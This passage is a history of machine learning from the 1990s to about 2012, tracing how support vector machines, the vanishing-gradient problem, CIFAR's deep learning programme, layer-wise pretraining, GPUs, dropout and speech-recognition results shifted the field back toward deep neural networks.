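Speech recognition had changed first. Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM how Fred Jelinek's group at IBM stopped writing grammar rules in the 1970s and instead estimated from a large body of text how likely one word is to follow another. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had typed up while defending itself against an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed a night for each sentence. Statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules across language processing by about 1992. Within AI itself,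 Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks won over people from both the symbolic and neural network camps. These networks link hypotheses to observations and revise the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives.

The people who rejected neural networks after 1995 mostly agreed with Hinton that machines should learn from examples, but they thought he had chosen a poor way of doing it. This disagreement was much narrower than the one with Minsky. These opponents were also better placed to judge, because they ran their methods on the same data as the neural network researchers and compared error rates.

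Neural networks lost favour even at NIPS, the annual neural network conference. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt (2003) recalled that the organisers had noticed that submissions in 2000 were less likely to be accepted if they had "neural networks" in the title, and more likely if they named support vector machines or Bayesian networks.

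### The widest margin

Each training example can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate for each input. If a straight line separates two classes of points, many other lines do too, and Rosenblatt's perceptron rule stops at the first one it finds. A support vector machine chooses the line that runs down the middle of the widest empty strip between the classes.

The machine computes a weighted sum w·x + b for each example x and answers according to its sign. Label the classes +1 and −1, and scale the weights so that the nearest points on either side give exactly +1 and −1. The strip then has a width of 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Making the strip as wide as possible therefore means making the weights as small as possible while every example stays on its own side:

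minimise ½‖w‖², subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

Here yᵢ is the label of example i. Only the examples on the edges of the strip affect the answer, and these are the support vectors. (Cortes and Vapnik's version also copes with overlapping classes, by letting some examples fall on the wrong side at a price.)

No straight line separates the four XOR cases, so the machine has to add a coordinate. Suppose it gives each case a third coordinate equal to the product x₁x₂, which is 1 only when both inputs are on. A plane can then separate the cases. Solving the problem above gives the weights 2, 2 and −4, with b = −1, so 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₁x₂ − 1 is +1 for the two mixed cases and −1 for the other two. Halving these values gives weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5, the same as the output weights and threshold in Olazaran's hand-built XOR network. The product replaces that network's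 hidden unit, but a person supplied the product in advance, whereas backpropagation has to learn what a hidden unit should detect.

With real images there are too many products to list. A 16 by 16 image has 256 pixels, and the products of up to four of them number about 186 million. Training, however, uses the examples only in pairs, through the inner product of one with another (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results). A kernel is a formula that gives the inner product in the enlarged space without ever constructing that space. For products of up to four pixels the formula is

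K(x, z) = (1 + x·z)⁴

The computer multiplies two images pixel by pixel, sums the products, adds 1 and raises the total to the fourth power. This takes little more than 256 multiplications, and it gives the same result as multiplying and summing 186 million suitably scaled coordinates.

### "They're not convex"

Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, which means its error surface is shaped like a bowl. A straight line between any two points on the surface never passes below it, so a procedure that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck above the lowest point.

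Neural networks fail this test, as XOR shows. Suppose a network with two hidden units, A and B, and no direct connections from input to output answers all four cases correctly. Swapping A and B, along with all their weights, gives a different setting of the weights but the same answers. In a bowl, the point halfway between two equally low points is at least as low as they are. But halfway between these two settings, A and B have identical weights, so the network in effect has a single hidden unit and cannot compute XOR. The error is therefore higher there, which means the surface has at least two valleys with a ridge between them.

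One of the French pioneers of deep learning told Cardon and colleagues that reviewers raised this objection to paper after paper for years. He called the reviewers "maths wizards, obsessed with optimization". He was hardly neutral, and their concern was sensible. Two laboratories that train a support vector machine on the same data with the same settings will get the same classifier, but if they train a neural network they may get different ones, depending on the starting weights, the step size and when they stop. If the result is poor, it is hard to tell whether the idea was wrong or the training went badly. A computer vision researcher who was on the other side of the dispute at the time told the same interviewers that perhaps five laboratories in the world could get these networks to work, and that his own had tried and failed.

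LeCun answered that his critics had the relation between theory and evidence backwards. In a 2007 talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", he presented results in which neural networks outperformed support vector machines, and he accused the field of suffering from "convexitis". He argued that "the theory is maladapted" if experiments keep showing something that no theorem guarantees.

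The exchange of A and B partly supports LeCun. A layer of 64 hidden units can be put in about 10⁸⁹ different orders, and each order gives a separate valley of exactly the same depth. Having many valleys does no harm if most of them are deep enough. Nobody could prove that they were, and he was relying on experience, as Rumelhart and Hinton had in 1986. His argument about the limits of the rival guarantee was stronger. A support vector machine finds the best solution for the kernel somebody has chosen, but if the kernel suits the task badly, that solution may still be a bad one.

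Bengio's group gave that point a mathematical form in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005), which returned to parity, the problem that Minsky and Papert had used against the perceptron. The group proved that a machine with a Gaussian kernel, the most popular choice, needs at least 2^(d−1) support vectors to compute the parity of d inputs. For 30 inputs, that is more than 500 million. A chain of 29 XOR networks with two units each computes the same function with 58 units. The proof covers only what each machine can represent. It doesn't show that a deep network could learn parity from examples, which is very hard, but it did give a precise reason to expect that several layers would be worth the trouble.

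Kernel methods also scaled poorly to large datasets. The standard method compares every pair of training examples, which means 3.6 billion comparisons for 60,000 images and a trillion for a million. The computation for each pass through the data when training a neural network grows only in proportion to the number of examples. Few researchers in the 1990s had a million labelled images, so this weakness was seldom a practical problem for support vector machines.

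### Why the signal vanished

LeCun's case assumed that researchers could train networks with many layers. In the 1990s they mostly couldn't, and local minima had little to do with it.

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of a unit, y(1 − y), every time the signal passes back through a layer of the smooth units described earlier, known as sigmoid units. That slope is at most 0.25, when y is 0.5. After ten layers, the slopes alone have cut the signal to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth, of its original size.

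The weights usually make matters worse. In the worked XOR example, the signal shrank to about a seventh between the output unit and hidden unit A, because it passed through a slope of 0.235 and a weight of 0.6. Ten such steps would leave about three billionths. Larger weights are not an easy cure. A weight of 4 would exactly cancel a slope of 0.25, but large weights tend to produce large sums, and the slope falls as the sum moves away from zero. At a sum of 2 the slope is 0.105, so each layer multiplies the signal by 0.42, and ten layers leave less than two ten-thousandths of it. If the units happen to stay near the middle of their range, weights above 4 have the opposite effect. A weight of 8 doubles the signal at every layer, and after ten layers it is a thousand times too large. (A unit that feeds many others collects a signal from each of them, which can make up some of the loss, although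 signals of opposite sign cancel.)

When the signal vanishes, the weights in the layers nearest the input barely change from their random starting values, and the layers above have to learn from scrambled information. Raising the learning rate for the whole network doesn't help, because steps large enough for the lowest layer would be far too large for the top one.

Sepp Hochreiter, a student at the Technical University of Munich, analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis, written in German under Jürgen Schmidhuber. He focused on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their previous state back in. For training purposes, a recurrent network that has read 100 words behaves like a network with 100 layers.

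Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi reached a more discouraging conclusion in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult* (1994). They trained recurrent networks to classify sequences by their first few items alone, with noise making up the rest, so the network had to store one piece of information and keep it. To do this reliably, the network must settle into a state that small disturbances do not dislodge. But in such a state, a small change to an early input has less and less effect at each later step. The training signal measures that effect, so the stability that makes the memory reliable also makes it hard to learn. The researchers tried several other training methods, and none removed the difficulty.

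This was one of the best arguments against deep and recurrent networks, and it came from people who believed in neural networks. Bengio, at least, knew about the problem and persisted anyway.

### What a fair-minded sceptic could see

Even on handwritten digits, the specialty of LeCun's networks, neural networks had no clear lead over support vector machines. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, the best single network that LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner reported in 1998 had an error rate of 0.8%, as did a support vector machine in the same comparison. In 2002 Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf got a support vector machine down to 0.56%, and the following year Simard and his colleagues at Microsoft reached 0.4% with a convolutional network. These differences amounted to a few digits in every thousand, and support vector machines were much easier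 to use.

Slides from the University of Toronto sum up the decade with "Neural networks wiped out again", and explain that other methods worked better on data sets of modest size. The slides date from 2015, when large data sets had already reversed the result, but there is some evidence that LeCun gave the same explanation at the time. The computer vision researcher who spoke to Cardon and colleagues remembered LeCun visiting his laboratory as a guest professor, when nobody wanted to have lunch with him. LeCun would say that his ten-layer network did as well as their methods. When they asked what was new about that, he replied that there wasn't enough data yet. The researcher was recalling this in 2018, after LeCun had won the argument, but the story reflects badly on the researcher himself.

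Two bets made at Bell Labs are a better record, because the parties wrote them down. In March 1995 Larry Jackel, the head of the department, bet Vapnik a dinner that by 2000 people would understand mathematically why large neural networks work well on large databases. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in his right mind would still be using neural networks like those of 1995. LeCun signed as the witness. Both men lost, since the networks were still in use in 2005 but nobody had been able to explain properly why they worked.

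A researcher who chose support vector machines in 2000 was therefore following the evidence. Rejecting a paper because its method was not convex was harder to defend, since the lack of a guarantee was a poor reason to ignore the method's measured error rate.

### Bengio's language model of 2003

Most language models of the time counted words, as IBM's had. To predict the next word, such a model used counts of how often each candidate had followed the last two or three words in its training text. But most possible sequences never occur in the training text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten words. A counting model trained on "the cat is walking in the bedroom" learns almost nothing from it about similar sentences, such as one about a dog running in a room.

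In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Bengio, Ducharme, Vincent and Jauvin gave each word its own list of between 30 and 100 numbers, initially random. The network looks up the lists for the last few words, joins them end to end and passes them through a hidden layer to an output layer, which gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Backpropagation then corrects the lists as well as the weights. Because "cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts, they receive similar corrections and end up with similar lists. Training on a sentence about a cat then also makes the corresponding sentence about a dog more probable. Hinton's family-tree network had learned such lists for 24 people in 1986, and Bengio's group did the same for about 17,000 words.

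They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is still choosing between, so lower is better. On the Brown corpus, about a million words of mixed American English, the neural model scored 252 and the best counting model 312. On 14 million words of news text the scores were 109 and 117.

The result showed that learned word representations could beat a strong statistical method on real text, but it also gave sceptics grounds for doubt. The gain was much smaller on the larger body of text, and both neural scores came from averaging the network's predictions with those of a counting model. Five passes through the news text had taken 40 processors three weeks. In 2003 somebody could reasonably have concluded that counting more words was a way to make progress with less computing.

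### The programme

By then Hinton's laboratory was small. Ilya Sutskever, a student there who later co-founded OpenAI, told Toronto Life that about ten students were working on neural networks and that jobs and funding were scarce. "We were outsiders," he said, "but we also felt like we had a rare insight".

In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, the computer vision researcher David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Their proposal, which Sandusky quotes, was first to study how the brain "learns and interprets visual information", and then to use the findings to build machines that learn as people do. The early members in Canada included Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas. LeCun, by then at New York University, joined from abroad, as did Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung and Max Welling. Sandusky also counts Ruslan Salakhutdinov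 among the international recruits, although he was a doctoral student of Hinton's in Toronto.

Mel Silverman, a physician who advised CIFAR on which programmes to support, later recalled a meeting of about 15 people in a Vancouver hotel, including biologists, engineers and computer scientists. He said he was impressed by how the others fell silent when Hinton spoke. One of them told him they were "kind of weird", which he took as a recommendation. A computer scientist in his job would probably have turned them down, so the grant does not show that informed outsiders had begun to change their minds. Silverman was judging the people and the ambition of the question, much as Mustard had in the 1980s.

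The programme held its first summer school in Toronto in 2005, a week of teaching for 28 students selected by competition. Hinton based it on a summer school for connectionists that he had helped run in the United States. The timetable for August 2007, in CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), shows how much of the programme was about brains. Hinton lectured on learning deep generative models and Bengio on "Deep Architectures for Baby AI". Bruno Olshausen spoke about what is and isn't known about biological vision, Hugh Wilson about what happens when the two eyes see different images, and Yair Weiss about illusions of lightness.

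CIFAR brought researchers together rather than running a laboratory. A federal evaluation by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017) describes the general arrangement, in which members receive some research money and typically meet two or three times a year. A programme lasts at least five years, and outside researchers review it before each renewal. The evaluation covers 2012 to 2016, but Hinton's account of the early years is consistent with it. In a 2014 remark reprinted in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019), he called the programme "crucial" and said that CIFAR's basic idea was to put the best people in contact so that they could exchange ideas. CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008, before the results that convinced the rest of the field, and again in 2014.

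### What it cost

Some published accounts put the programme's budget at about $10 million a year, others at about $10 million over ten years. Neither Sandusky nor Farrow, both writing for CIFAR, gives a figure, so the exact amount is uncertain. The institute's overall finances make $10 million a year very hard to believe.

The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists one agreement with CIFAR, worth $25 million from April 2007 to August 2011, or a little under $6 million a year for all its programmes together. CIFAR also had money from provinces and private donors, but not enough to support the claim. Even in 2016–2021, its core activities cost about $21 million a year, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) Canada funding to CIFAR*. It ran 14 programmes in 2017, so an equal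 share would have been $1.5 million a year. A budget of around $1 million a year for Hinton's programme fits these figures, while $10 million a year would have taken most of the institute's money.

Spread over a dozen or more members, $1 million a year was enough for travel, meetings, a summer school and some support for students and postdoctoral researchers. It would not have paid for many salaries or computers.

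### The meeting in Vancouver, 2007

When NIPS met in Vancouver in December 2007, the group held its own meeting nearby. Cardon and colleagues say that the conference had refused the group's papers, so the group's members drove participants to the Hyatt Hotel for a separate event. They say LeCun gave his talk on convexity there. Those involved usually say instead that the organisers had turned down a proposal for a workshop on deep learning.

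The second version is more likely. NIPS had accepted papers on deep networks from both Bengio's and LeCun's groups the year before, which makes a general refusal unlikely. A rejected workshop is also a much smaller grievance, since conferences regularly receive more proposals than they can accept. The story has become exaggerated over time, and so has the recollection of one of Cardon's interviewees that "you couldn't publish a paper" on neural networks before 2010. Bengio's language model appeared at NIPS in 2000 and in a leading journal three years later. Publishing had become harder, and at some computer vision conferences perhaps very hard, but the group was never shut out of NIPS, the main venue for its subject.

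The meeting does show that the group had learned to organise. Cardon and colleagues describe 2005 to 2008 as a deliberate campaign to win back machine learning. As part of it, the group called support vector machines "shallow" and neural networks "deep", which made the rival method sound inferior regardless of its error rate.

### Was CIFAR the only support?

Cardon and colleagues write that in the lean years from 1995 to 2007 the "exclusive support" of the researchers around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio came from CIFAR. The dates rule this out, because the 2004 programme did not exist for most of that period and, judging by CIFAR's timeline, the institute's first AI programme had probably ended by the mid-1990s.

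According to CIFAR's profile of Hinton, he spent 1998 to 2001 in London, setting up the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London with money from a British charity, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation. In his best-known paper of 2006, on pretraining, Hinton and his co-authors thanked the federal research council NSERC, the Gatsby foundation and two other Canadian funds. The paper also noted that he was a CIFAR fellow and held a Canada Research Chair, a post financed by the federal government. Bengio had held such a chair since 2000. Its title was "Statistical Learning Algorithms", which suggests that he knew which terms were in fashion.

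LeCun worked in industry, first at AT&T and then at NEC, until he moved to New York University in 2003. Soon afterwards DARPA (formerly ARPA), the Pentagon agency that had once funded symbolic AI, was funding his group's work on vision for an off-road robot.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warned against this kind of claim in its 2017 evaluation. It found it difficult to attribute any particular success to CIFAR, because most of the projects the institute supports have other funders too, and its fellows do much of the relevant work in their ordinary jobs. From 2004, CIFAR seems to have been the only funder paying these researchers to work together as a group. That may have mattered more than the amount of money suggests, as Hinton believes. But ordinary university posts and public grants had sustained neural network research for the nine years before that.

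### Work outside Canada

Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, names four groups that kept developing neural networks after the mid-1990s: Hinton's in Toronto, Bengio's in Montreal, LeCun's in New York and Schmidhuber's in Lugano, Switzerland. Two were outside Canada, and Schmidhuber's had no part in the CIFAR programme.

His group also had the most direct answer to the vanishing gradient. In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) designed a recurrent network, usually called the LSTM, around a memory cell. At each step the cell's value is carried forward multiplied by exactly 1, so an error signal travelling back through the cell is also multiplied by 1 and does not fade. A factor of 0.9 would leave less than 0.003% of the signal after 100 steps. Units called gates, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, learn when to let new information into the cell and when to let the stored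 value affect the rest of the network. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins later added a gate that lets the cell forget. In the original experiments the network linked events more than 1,000 steps apart, which Bengio's 1994 analysis had suggested was out of reach for ordinary recurrent networks. The tasks were artificial, and for some years few people outside the group took much notice.

Hochreiter did the early work in Munich, where Schmidhuber also held a professorship from 2004. A history that follows only the Canadian group leaves out almost all of this research, although its researchers shared the Canadians' faith in neural networks and their unpopularity, and developed the LSTM, one of the most useful inventions of the period.

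In California, Terrence Sejnowski, Hinton's collaborator on the Boltzmann machine, ran a large laboratory at the Salk Institute and led the foundation behind NIPS. In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari at the RIKEN institute worked on the mathematics of how networks learn, and Kunihiko Fukushima went on refining the neocognitron. In Finland, Seppo Linnainmaa had published the general form of the backpropagation calculation in Helsinki in 1970, and Teuvo Kohonen's laboratory near the city was known for the self-organising map, a network that arranges similar examples close together on a grid without needing labels.

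Cardon and colleagues counted publications by approach, not by country, so their figures don't give Canada's share. Kohonen's laboratory compiled a bibliography of more than 3,000 papers on the self-organising map alone, up to 1997, which gives some idea of how much work went on outside Canada. There were many neural network researchers throughout these years, but only a small minority believed that networks with many layers, learning their own features from examples, would eventually see, listen and use language better than anything else.

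## The experiments that won the field over, 2006–2012

In 2005 the researchers who believed in networks with many layers still had no reliable way to train one. Deep networks often did worse than networks with one or two hidden layers, but few papers reported this because researchers seldom publish failures. LeCun's convolutional networks were the main exception, because shared weights left them with far fewer values to learn. Between 2006 and 2012, results on recognizing digits, speech, traffic signs and photographs changed most researchers' minds.

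### Training one layer at a time

In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh avoided the vanishing gradient by training each layer separately, starting at the bottom. Their building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine, a simpler relative of the Boltzmann machine Hinton had worked on in the 1980s. The restricted version has one layer of visible units, which hold the image, and one of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, with the same weight in both directions, but units in the same layer do not connect to each other. The hidden units therefore cannot influence one another when the image is fixed, so the computer can set them all in one step instead of waiting for the network to settle.

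Each unit is either on or off, partly at random. If vᵢ is the state of pixel i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between that pixel and hidden unit j, and bⱼ is the hidden unit's bias, then the hidden unit turns on with probability

p(hⱼ = 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = bⱼ + v₁w₁ⱼ + v₂w₂ⱼ + …

This is the same smooth curve that Rumelhart and his colleagues used for backpropagation, now giving a probability. Training needs no labels:

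1. Set the visible units to a training image and switch the hidden units on or off according to their probabilities.
2. Record which pairs of visible and hidden units are on together.
3. Use the hidden units to set the visible units through the same weights, which produces a reconstruction of the image.
4. Set the hidden units again from the reconstruction, and record the pairs again.
5. Change each weight by Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction), where ε is the learning rate and the angle brackets give how often the two units are on together.

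Suppose a pixel and a hidden unit are on together for 60% of the training images but only 40% of the reconstructions. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.02, which makes them come on together more often in later reconstructions. Once the two percentages match, the weight stops changing. To apply the rule exactly, one would update the two layers in turn until the machine reached equilibrium, and then measure the second percentage. Hinton had found in 2002 that a single round trip between the layers usually works well enough.

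After training the first machine on the pixels, Hinton and colleagues froze its weights and ran every image through it. They then trained a second machine on the activity of the first one's hidden units, and a third on the activity of the second's. The third machine also received the correct label, through ten extra units. The resulting network had 784 pixels at the bottom and hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. Each layer took a few hours to train, and once all three were trained, the network misread 2.49% of the MNIST test digits. A slower stage then adjusted all the layers together and cut the error to 1.25%, bringing the total computing time to about a week.

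Each layer learns from its own reconstructions, so no error signal has to travel down through the layers above. A second reason for leaving the labels until late, according to Hinton and colleagues, is that a label contains very little information. Choosing among ten digits takes about 3.3 bits, so 60,000 labels supply about 200,000 bits, while the network had about 1.7 million weights to set. The images contain far more information than the labels.

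They also had a theorem of the kind reviewers had been asking for. If each machine trains with the exact rule, adding a layer can only improve a lower bound on the probability that the network gives to the training images. They admitted that the guarantee does not hold with the single round trip, but they used that shortcut anyway because it was much faster.

### A lead of 15 digits

The published comparison used a version of the MNIST task in which the methods receive no information about which pixels are neighbours.

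| Method | Errors on 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, trained one at a time | 125 |
| Support vector machine | 140 |
| Backpropagation, two hidden layers | 151 |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer | 153 |

A lead of 15 digits is small. When Hinton and colleagues left their finished network running for another six weeks, its test error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, a range of 19 digits. Methods that did use knowledge of images had already done far better, including Simard's convolutional network at 0.4%. Researchers who were happy with support vector machines didn't have to change their minds because of this table.

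The achievement was training a densely connected network with three hidden layers at all, and making it competitive. The network could also run in reverse. When the label unit for a digit was held on, the top layers settled into a pattern typical of that digit, and the lower layers turned the pattern into an image of the handwritten digit.

### Bengio's test of why it worked

The 2006 result left open whether the benefit came from restricted Boltzmann machines in particular or from training the layers separately. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues compared several ways of preparing a deep network for MNIST before fine-tuning it with backpropagation. One alternative was to train each layer as an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input from its hidden layer.

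| Preparation | Test error |
|---|---|
| Deep network, layers pretrained as restricted Boltzmann machines | 1.2% |
| Deep network, layers pretrained as autoencoders | 1.4% |
| Deep network, layers pretrained using the labels | 2.0% |
| Deep network, no pretraining | 2.4% |
| Shallow network, no pretraining | 1.9% |

Autoencoders did nearly as well as restricted Boltzmann machines, so the latter were not essential. Pretraining with the labels helped much less. Without any pretraining, the deep network did worse than the shallow one, as researchers had been finding for years.

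Even without pretraining, the deep network made almost no errors on the training images. This didn't fit the group's explanation that pretraining helped by solving a difficult optimisation problem, since backpropagation seemed to have found a good solution without it. The group suspected that the top layers were fitting the training set by themselves, using whatever the badly trained lower layers passed up. To test this, they cut the top hidden layer to 20 units, too few to fit the training set alone. The network without pretraining now misread 0.59% of its training images, while the pretrained networks still misread none.

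The results on other kinds of data were mixed. One task was to classify the next month's return on a cotton futures contract from 13 averages of past returns over periods of up to 504 days. A network pretrained with the standard on-off units got 45.0% of the test set wrong, compared with 43.0% for a network without pretraining. When Bengio and colleagues changed the input units to suit continuous values, the error fell to 35.8%, and it fell to 31.4% when they also let the targets influence the first layer's training. On a second task, using measurements of abalone, pretraining made almost no difference. The 2006 paper showed that the method could help a great deal but needed adapting to each problem.

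Pretraining spread first among people already close to the group. Hinton (2007) taught the method at NIPS in a tutorial, *Deep Belief Nets*, the same year the organisers rejected the group's workshop proposal. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* page still lists the two 2006 papers first among the programme's selected publications.

### Graphics cards

Pretraining made deep networks trainable, but large ones still took weeks to train. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng moved the training to a graphics card made for video games. They wanted to train a deep network with 100 million weights, while those in the papers they surveyed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million.

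Each unit in a layer computes its weighted sum independently of the others, so a processor with many simple cores can compute the sums at the same time. Raina's group used an Nvidia GTX 280, a card with 240 cores. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers on it took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that time went on calculation, and the rest went on copying numbers to and from the computer's main memory. The group therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the images over in large batches.

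A graphics card processed a million examples for a restricted Boltzmann machine with 45 million weights in 29 minutes, while a computer with a dual-core processor took almost 35 hours. This speedup of more than 70 times was the largest in the tests. The card was 13 times faster for a small Boltzmann machine and about 10 times faster for networks whose units each took input from only part of the image. It trained a network of 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks.

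Ng belonged to the CIFAR programme, but this work was done at Stanford with funding from DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. Military funding was now helping to speed up Hinton's method, though he had left the United States partly to avoid such funding.

Google tried using more computers instead. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled images from the internet, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores for three days. One of its units learned to respond strongly to human faces, although nobody had told the network which images contained faces.

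### Units, starting weights and dropout

Other improvements made backpropagation itself work better in deep networks. The simplest was the rectified linear unit, which outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is therefore 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. The slopes of ten active rectified units in a row leave the error signal unchanged, whereas the slopes of ten sigmoid units would shrink it to a millionth of its size or less. An inactive unit blocks the signal, but the lower layers still receive a usable correction as long as enough units are active for each example.

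LeCun's group reported in 2009 that rectification greatly improved object recognition. Vinod Nair and Hinton used rectified units in restricted Boltzmann machines in 2010. A year later, Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio showed that deep networks of these units could train well without pretraining. Fukushima had used such units in Japan in the 1970s.

The signal also passes through the weights, so their starting values matter. Suppose each unit receives 1,000 inputs, and the starting weights are random numbers centred on zero with a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.01. Positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Each layer multiplies the signal's size by about √1,000 × 0.01 = 0.316, so ten layers shrink it to about 1/100,000 of its original size. With a typical weight of 1/√1,000, or about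 0.032, the factor is 1 and the signal keeps its size.

The same condition applies to the error signal travelling backwards, except that the number of units in the next layer replaces the number of inputs. In 2010 Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise, which was to set the variance of the starting weights (the square of their typical size) to 2 divided by the sum of the two numbers. Researchers had been choosing starting weights by habit, and part of what had looked like a basic weakness of deep networks came from those choices.

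Dropout dealt with a different problem. A network with millions of weights can memorise its training examples and then do badly on new ones. In 2012 Hinton and four of his current and former students proposed switching off each hidden unit with a probability of one half every time the network processes a training example. A unit then can't depend on any particular other unit, so it has to learn something that is useful in combination with many others. During testing, all the units stay on and the program halves their outgoing weights to compensate. On the same version of MNIST as in 2006, dropout cut the errors of an ordinary network without pretraining from about 160 to 130. Dropping some of the pixels as well cut them to about 110, fewer than the pretrained network of 2006 had made.

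### Speech recognition

The first large commercial laboratories to change their minds did so because of speech recognition. A speech recogniser of the 2000s cut a recording into short overlapping slices, one every hundredth of a second. It then used a hidden Markov model, which treats each speech sound as a short sequence of states, to search for the most probable sequence of sounds. Gaussian mixture models, which describe the typical acoustic measurements for a state as a sum of bell curves, scored how well each slice matched each state. Engineers had been refining these models for decades.

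Two of Hinton's students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, replaced the mixture models with a deep pretrained network but kept the hidden Markov model. The network took in several neighbouring slices at once and gave a probability for each of the Markov model's 183 states. Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan had built similar hybrids around 1990, but their networks had only one hidden layer.

Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton tested a neural network on TIMIT, recordings of 630 Americans reading sentences. The error rate counts wrong, missing and extra speech sounds. In 2009 they reported an error rate of 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result in their comparison. By 2012 a network with eight layers had reached 20.7%, against 21.7% for the best system based on mixture models.

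These were small gains on a small collection, and many methods that do well on TIMIT fail on real speech. The students made the difference by taking their method into companies. Dahl and Mohamed interned at Microsoft, and another Toronto student, Navdeep Jaitly, went to Google. In November 2012 researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint paper comparing the two approaches on the companies' own tasks. Both systems in each row of this table trained on the same speech.

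| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with mixture models | Error with deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The Bing figures are the percentage of sentences with at least one mistake, and the others are word error rates. For telephone conversations, the older method needed 2,000 hours of speech to reach an error rate of 18.6%, about what the network achieved with 309 hours. The relative improvement on broadcast news was only 7%, so the network's advantage varied widely between tasks.

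The companies' decision to adopt the students' method is better evidence than anything from the digit experiments, because they had spent years on mixture models and would have lost nothing by rejecting the new method. They adopted it after testing it on their own data, and before the image contest that usually gets credit for the change.

In the joint paper, a six-layer network had an error rate of 22.4% on TIMIT with pretraining and 23.4% when it started from random weights. Even without pretraining, it beat most of the older systems.

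### Plain backpropagation in Lugano

Meanwhile, Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland was training deep networks without pretraining. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether deep networks failed under ordinary backpropagation or just needed more training than anyone had given them. They trained five fully connected networks, with between two and nine hidden layers, on the same model of graphics card that Raina's group had used.

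Before each pass through the 60,000 MNIST images, their program slightly rotated, stretched or slanted every digit and added small distortions like those caused by an unsteady hand. The network therefore hardly ever trained on the same image twice, which provided enough examples for its 12 million weights.

The best network had five hidden layers, shrinking from 2,500 units to 500, and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. For 30 of those 35, its second guess was correct. The best earlier results were 39 errors, from a pretrained convolutional network developed in LeCun's laboratory, and 40, from Simard's. Cireşan and colleagues called their result significantly better, which is a strong claim for a difference of four digits. They didn't need to win, though. A plain network that merely matched the more elaborate ones was enough to show that pretraining could be unnecessary. (The comparison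 with Hinton's 125 errors is not a fair one, because his network trained on unaltered images.)

Training the best network took almost five days on the card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than the computer's main processor. The processor would have needed around six months, which largely explains why nobody had done the experiment before. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

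Their choice of units and starting weights probably helped too. They used a stretched S-shaped curve that LeCun had recommended in the 1990s, which has a slope of about 1.14 at its centre, compared with 0.25 for the sigmoid. Their starting weights lay between −0.05 and 0.05, with a typical size of 0.029. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, the weights multiply the signal by about 0.91 and the curve's slope multiplies it by up to 1.14, so at the start of training the signal stays close to its original size. The network with nine hidden layers trained successfully, though it made 44 errors, slightly more than the one with five.

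The group then combined networks into committees, taking a vote or an average of their answers. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, a 2011 paper from Lugano, reports a further improvement on MNIST from networks that were each given digits corrected differently for width and slant.

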